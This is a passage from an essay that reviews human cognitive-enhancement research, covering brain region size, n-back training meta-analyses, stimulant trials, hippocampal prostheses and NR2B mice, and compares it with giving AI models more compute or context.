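A larger area can also have a drawback. Song, Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013), in *Variability in visual cortex size reflects tradeoff*, found that people with a larger V1 could distinguish smaller differences in the tilt of a pattern, but the pattern's surroundings had less influence on how they saw it. This made them less prone to a visual illusion, though it also suggests that their V1 combined information across the scene less. The results held in a second group of 20 people. V1 size had no clear relation to how well people distinguished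 levels of brightness or contrast.

Song and colleagues think that connections within a larger V1 are not proportionally longer, so its neurons are less interconnected. A computer simulation built on this assumption produced the same tradeoff. If they are right, a larger V1 differs from a smaller one in its wiring as well as its capacity.

These studies are all small, and none changed the size of anyone's visual cortex. In all of them, the size of a region predicted particular skills that depend on it. They provide no evidence on whether a person with a large V4 reasons better.

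### Giving a region a different job

In people who are blind from birth, the visual cortex receives no input from the eyes. In *Early 'visual' cortex activation correlates with superior verbal memory performance*, Amedi, Raz and colleagues scanned ten such people while they recalled word lists they had already learned. Their visual cortex was strongly active, although the task gave them nothing to hear or touch. It was also active when they read Braille and when they thought of a verb to go with a noun, such as "read" for "book". Sighted people showed no such activity in the memory task.

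The blind participants also had better verbal memory than the sighted ones. Ehud Zohary, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that the people with the most activity in their visual cortex had particularly good memories. *Right Occipital Cortex Activation Correlates with Superior Odor Processing Performance* reports a similar link for identifying smells. The activity seems to help blind people perform at least some language tasks, since they made more mistakes in reading Braille and in finding verbs when researchers briefly disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses.

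This is perhaps the closest human equivalent to the diverted processing power that Yudkowsky described, since tissue that normally serves one ability comes to serve another. But it happens over years of development, and the connections change too. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* found that people born blind had closer coordination than sighted people between the activity of several visual areas and that of Broca's area, an important language region.

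Practice could also explain the better memory. *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* points out that blind people have to rely more on memory, and that even blind children develop stronger memory skills. More practice might produce both a better memory and a more active visual cortex. In the terms used for language models, this is retrained use.

### Adding genes and cells to mice

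Experiments on animals can change the brain rather than rely on natural differences. Some use ARHGAP11B, a gene that humans have and chimpanzees don't, which makes certain cells in the developing cortex multiply more before they produce neurons. In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice bred with this gene had a larger cortex as adults, with more neurons in its upper layers, and showed more flexible memory.

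However, the mice were also less anxious, and a bolder animal may do better on some tests because it explores more. The gene had already enlarged the developing cortex in ferrets and marmosets, so the effect on growth isn't limited to mice. But the marmoset experiment couldn't test behavior because it ended before birth.

In 2013, Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. Glial cells support neurons and influence how the connections between them change. The human cells spread and matured, and many became astrocytes, a type of glial cell that is larger and more complex in humans than in mice. As adults, these mice learned a maze faster, remembered the locations of objects better and learned more quickly to associate a sound or a place with a shock.

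Control mice received transplants of mouse glial cells, and their learning did not improve. The benefit therefore came from the kind of cell, not from the transplant or the additional cells. The human cells passed on chemical signals about three times as fast as the mouse cells, and connections between neurons strengthened more readily. This is more like improving the learning method than giving the same method more compute.

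### Larger or reorganized?

Human evolution is the best-known case of brain tissue and ability increasing together. A region that had grown by itself would tell us more about single regions, but biologists disagree about how often that happens. In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared 131 mammal species and found that total brain size predicts the size of most brain parts well. They argued that the parts grow together because they share a developmental timetable. Robert Barton and Paul Harvey replied in 2000 that parts with closely related functions have also evolved together, independently of the rest of the brain.

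Both can be true, since a strong general trend can have exceptions. Among people, the size of one region can vary independently of the others. In Kurzawski and colleagues' sample, the size of V4 was almost unrelated to the size of the other three maps.

The dispute matters most for the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and keeping a goal in mind. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon estimated that this region is about twice as large in humans as expected for a primate with a brain that size. Yudkowsky used this estimate when discussing how humans came to differ from other apes. If the estimate is right, much of the tissue added during human evolution went to one region.

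Later measurements suggest a difference well short of a doubling, or none. In 2016, Mariana Gabi and colleagues reported that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues found that the region's share of the cortex's volume is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The results depend partly on whether researchers count neurons or measure volume, and on where they draw the region's borders, which are hard to match across species.

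This leaves two main readings of the human case. One is that human ability comes mostly from having a larger brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it has roughly 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. Lee and colleagues say their family and genetic results are a reason to consider whether natural selection for intelligence drove the growth in brain size.

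On the other reading, new organization mattered more. In Yudkowsky's account, human ancestors gradually acquired more complex mental machinery but lacked general intelligence until all the necessary parts were in place. A modest final change could then have a large effect, much as fixing a bottleneck does in a system whose other parts already work well.

A rough calculation favors the second reading. A human brain is about 900 cubic centimeters larger than a chimpanzee's. If each 100 cubic centimeters added 0.14 standard deviations, as among Nave and colleagues' British adults, the whole difference would add about 1.3 standard deviations, or 19 IQ points. That is roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top tenth of the population, far too small to explain why people have mathematics and chimpanzees don't. But the calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear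 well beyond the data, and it seemed to weaken at the extremes even within Nave and colleagues' sample. If abilities such as language require a brain above a certain size, scale could have contributed much more than this estimate.

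## Does strengthening one human faculty raise general ability?

Researchers have tried to strengthen single mental faculties with practice, drugs and electrical stimulation, because they can't enlarge one region of a healthy adult's brain. Much of this work has aimed at working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person uses it.

### Why working memory looked like the bottleneck

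Human working memory can hold about four chunks, which are groups of items that a person remembers as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognizes each group. The limit also depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colors, or one or two shaded cubes. According to research reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026), people recall about three chunks when experimenters prevent silent rehearsal.

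Practice can raise a person's score on a memory test without increasing their memory capacity. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who could repeat 7 digits at first and nearly 80 after more than 200 hours of practice. He was a runner and grouped the digits into race times, so he remembered 3492 as a mile time of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

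People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general factor behind this tendency *g*. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is closely related to *g*. Tests of fluid intelligence often use matrices, which are grids of patterns with one pattern missing.

Working memory predicts fluid intelligence well. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews an analysis of 86 samples in which working memory and intelligence correlated at 0.48 on average, twice the correlation between brain volume and intelligence. The correlation was 0.72 and 0.85 in two analyses that allowed for the imprecision of individual tests. Some of the correlation may come from overlapping questions, because several studies used arithmetic to measure both abilities.

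Hagemann and colleagues also tested whether reasoning depends on working memory by having 60 people do a matrix test and a second task at the same time. People solved fewer matrices when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. The second tasks accounted for 15% of the variation in matrix scores and 40% of the variation in scores on working memory tests.

So reasoning needs working memory, but reducing its capacity doesn't show whether increasing it would help. In short games, a larger memory table made no difference to Stockfish's play, although it would presumably have played worse with almost no table. Researchers had to increase working memory to find out whether it is a bottleneck.

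### The n-back experiments

The best-known training task is the dual n-back. Every three seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen and the person hears a letter. The person reports whether the position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. With *n* = 2, the third letter in K, T, K is a match. The program raises *n* when the person does well and lowers it when they do badly.

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that working memory training made people better at matrix tests. Volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more than people who did no training, and those who trained on more days gained more. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence without practicing the tests.

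Redick, Shipstead and colleagues later pointed out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that this result pooled four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people per group. The experiments used different tests and time limits, and only two of the four found a benefit for reasoning. The main comparisons were also with people who were given nothing to do between the two tests. Volunteers who have spent weeks on a demanding program may try harder on the second test because they expect to have improved.

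An active control group deals with this problem. Its members do equally demanding training that shouldn't strengthen the faculty in question. The group serves the same purpose as the unlooped twin in the looping experiments.

Redick and colleagues compared three groups, 73 people in all. One group practiced the dual n-back, an active control group practiced finding a letter F among Es and Ts, and the third did no training. The search displays became harder as people improved. Both training groups did 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and all three groups took 17 tests before, during and after this period. Both training groups became much better at their own task, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the abilities tested. The n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence.

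*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a similar trial in which the active control group practiced tracking moving objects. The gains on the trained tasks lasted at least six months, but no other ability improved.

### What the combined studies show

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. The table gives the approximate gains relative to control groups:

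| Type of test | Gain in standard deviations | On a scale like IQ |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task or one very similar | 0.8 | 12 points |
| Other working memory tasks | 0.3 | 4 or 5 points |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | under 0.1 | under 1.5 points |

Improvement on tasks unlike the trained one, as in the last row, is called far transfer. It would be small even if working memory strongly affected intelligence. Suppose that working memory's effect on intelligence explains the whole correlation between them, and that training adds 0.3 standard deviations of working memory. Intelligence should then rise by $0.3 \times 0.48 \approx 0.14$ standard deviations if the correlation is 0.48, or by about 0.26 if it is 0.85. A simple comparison needs about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably. Redick and colleagues' trial could therefore rule out the large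 gains that some earlier studies had reported, but not a gain of two or three IQ points.

Combined studies have enough people to detect such a gain, so researchers have argued mainly about which studies to count. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* breaks down Melby-Lervåg and colleagues' results for n-back training. The gain in nonverbal ability was 0.26 standard deviations compared with untreated groups, but 0.15 compared with active control groups. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because in four of the five comparisons with the largest effects, the control group's scores fell for no clear reason, and by more than the trained group's rose.

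Defenders of working memory training deny that the type of control group explains the gains. In *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016) stood by their earlier finding that n-back training improves fluid intelligence. In a later analysis, Au and other researchers found that active and untreated control groups did not differ meaningfully in performance. If expectations alone raised scores, the active groups should have done better than the untreated ones.

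Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reply that this later analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed far transfer with improvement on similar tasks. They find little or no placebo effect on similar tasks either. Their own summary covers working memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games, with nearly 22,000 people. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations before any correction. It was 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

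Another defense is that training helps some people even though the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that for the average to be zero, training would also have to harm others by as much, which seems unlikely.

A newer analysis is more favorable to the n-back. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of healthy people and separated updating tasks such as the n-back, in which the contents of memory keep changing, from span tasks, in which people hold a list in memory. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.18 standard deviations and abilities outside working memory by 0.12. Span training had almost no effect on updating tasks (0.05) or other abilities (0.01), though the differences between the two kinds of training could be due to chance.

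If the 0.18 is a real increase in working memory, the correlations predict a gain of 0.09 to 0.15 in intelligence, so the observed 0.12 is about what a causal link would produce. But 0.12 is also Gobet and Sala's figure before correction, and Fu and colleagues didn't compare studies that used active control groups with studies that used untreated ones. At best, n-back training might add about two IQ points.

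### Drugs that increase effort

Some healthy people hope to think better by taking methylphenidate or amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, or modafinil, which keeps people awake. Taking these drugs is more like changing a setting than training is, because the drugs don't add brain tissue or teach anything.

Stimulants have small average effects in healthy adults. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of single doses and found gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil and no clear gain for dextroamphetamine. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* summarizes an earlier review, which found that methylphenidate helped memory somewhat but didn't significantly improve attention, planning or self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help learning mainly when the test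 comes after a delay. The drugs may therefore help the brain store what a person has learned.

In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested the drugs on a harder kind of problem, the knapsack problem. A person chooses from items with different weights and values and tries to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. An obvious method is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. Someone using the obvious method takes the first item and has no room for another, so the total value is 9. The best choice is the other two, which are worth 14 together.

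Forty adults aged 18 to 35 each took part in four sessions, one for each of the three drugs and one for a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was given in each session. The participants solved about half the problems overall, and the drugs had no significant effect on this rate. However, the value of their final selections was slightly lower with the drugs.

The drugs did make people work harder. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also added or removed about six more items per attempt with methylphenidate and seven more with dextroamphetamine. The increases with modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. But with all three drugs, each of these moves added less value on average. People's first full knapsacks also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they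 searched less systematically.

The people who gained the most value per move with the placebo tended to fall below average with a drug, while those who gained the least tended to rise above average. A drug that shows no average benefit on a particular task may therefore still help some people and hurt others.

More effort can improve results on other tasks. In 2017, Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo before timed games against a computer. Players thought for longer on methylphenidate or modafinil and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, both drugs improved the players' results. A chess player who examines more moves can find a better one, but the extra moves in the knapsack trial seem to have been more random.

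### Electrical stimulation of memory

Some epilepsy patients have electrodes in their brains for days or weeks so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. With the patients' consent, researchers can use these electrodes to test whether stimulation improves memory. In many early experiments, it made memory worse. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists several of these experiments, in which researchers stimulated the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, or the tissue around it.

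In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) stimulated patients' brains only when the patients seemed likely to forget. The 25 patients studied lists of 12 words, did some arithmetic and then recalled as many words as they could. A program learned from recordings of earlier sessions which patterns of brain activity came before forgetting. It was only moderately accurate, and would correctly rank a word that a patient later remembered against one that the patient forgot 61% of the time.

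Whenever the program predicted that the patient would probably forget a word, it triggered half a second of stimulation. Stimulating the side of the temporal lobe made patients 15% more likely to recall the word. These patients had recalled about 26% of words in the earlier sessions, so the gain would be about four percentage points. Stimulation elsewhere didn't help. In a later trial with 47 patients, stimulating the same area helped only near the fibers that connect it to other regions, according to *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*.

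A hippocampal prosthesis is meant to supply the content of a signal as well as its timing. In a healthy hippocampus, area CA3 sends signals to area CA1. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded both areas while epilepsy patients memorized pictures. They used the recordings to build a model that predicted CA1's activity from CA3's, then stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern. They reported relative improvements of 37% on a test after a short delay and 35% on a later one.

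Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, analyzed 25 patients from the same pool. Each patient touched a picture on a screen and then had to pick it out from among others. At least 15 minutes later, the patient had to recognize the picture again. The table shows the share of these later answers that were correct. The matching stimulation pattern came from the patient's own recordings, and the mismatched one was random or belonged to another kind of picture.

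| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury (11) | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated mild or moderate injury (7) | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury (7) | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The matching pattern raised scores by about ten points in every group. Mismatched patterns didn't help and may have harmed the patients with serious injuries, so the information in the signal seems to matter. But the analysis left out pictures of buildings, for which one version of the stimulation had always lowered scores, so the averages may be too favorable.

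Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results with 14 patients in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. They used a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five kinds of picture. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture type, with almost two improvements for every decline. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This suggests that the device partly repairs weak memory, and gives little reason to expect it to improve healthy memory. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes memory prostheses as still largely exploratory.

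All of these patients had epilepsy, and about half of those in the two prosthesis studies had impaired memory. The trials measured only memory for words or pictures, so they didn't test whether better memory improves reasoning.

### Mice with a changed receptor

A genetic change in mice had broader effects than any of these methods. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues bred mice that made extra NR2B, a component of the NMDA receptor. This receptor helps strengthen the connection between two neurons that are active at about the same time. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, so the neurons can fire slightly further apart in time and still strengthen their connection. Young animals naturally have more NR2B than adults.

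As adults, the mice recognized familiar objects after longer delays and learned more quickly where a hidden platform was in a pool. They were also quicker to fear a place or sound paired with a shock, and quicker to stop fearing it once the shocks ended. Changing one component therefore improved several kinds of learning, probably because they all depend on the same process. In 2001, another team found that the mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

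Like the transplanted human glial cells, the extra NR2B changes how the brain learns. The experiment shows that improving one part can have wide benefits if many abilities depend on it. But all these tests involved learning or memory, so they don't show whether the mice became better at solving problems.

### More time, and pen and paper

People can also do more with the same brain by taking longer or writing things down, which are the closest human equivalents of a larger token budget and an external memory.

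In 2004, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley measured the effect of extra time on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They removed questions from some sections without changing the time limit, which gave students up to about 50% more time per question. Scores on the remaining questions rose by less than 10 points in the verbal sections and less than 30 in mathematics, on a scale from 200 to 800. Students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing, presumably because they lacked the knowledge or methods to use the time.

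Extra time helps more when the time limit is too short for people to reach all the questions. In Jaeggi and colleagues' experiments, people who had 10 minutes for a 29-question matrix test scored much lower than those who had 20. The two groups were made up of different people, so time may not explain the whole difference. In the knapsack trial, people reached the four-minute limit in only about 1% of attempts, so a longer limit would have made almost no difference.

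Pen and paper directly reduce the load on working memory. To multiply 347 by 286, a person can multiply 347 by 6, 80 and 200, then add the results (2,082, 27,760 and 69,400) to get 99,242. Doing this mentally requires remembering the original numbers, the earlier results and the current step, which is usually more than four chunks. On paper, the person only has to think about a few digits at a time. But a person who had never learned to multiply would gain little from the paper.

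Notes can also move the bottleneck. The program in the knapsack trial showed the total weight and value of the chosen items, so people didn't have to remember or add them. They still solved only about half of the problems, because they had to find the right combination among many.

### How well the analogy holds

The training experiments are the most thorough of these studies but the least like adding compute, because practice changes what a person has learned and adds no hardware. The failure of far transfer shows that getting better at a memory task doesn't make people generally smarter. The experiments don't test whether a person who could hold eight chunks in working memory instead of four would reason better, because nobody has found a way to give a healthy adult that much more working memory.

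Machines allow a more direct test, since an engineer can enlarge a model's context window without changing its weights. Where such tests exist, they are better evidence about machines than human studies are. The human studies are more useful as a warning against inferring a bottleneck from a correlation. Working memory predicts intelligence better than almost any other single faculty, yet training it has produced little or no general benefit. Similarly, higher scores among models with larger context windows are only weak evidence that the larger windows caused them.

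Easy gains may also be rarer in brains than in machines. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argue that if a simple change would make people more capable, we should ask why evolution hasn't already made it. Often the change has a drawback, such as a need for more food or, perhaps, the NR2B mice's greater sensitivity to pain. Developers, by contrast, often set a model's default effort below the level that gives the best answers, because users also care about price and speed. Such a model has unused capability that more compute can bring out.
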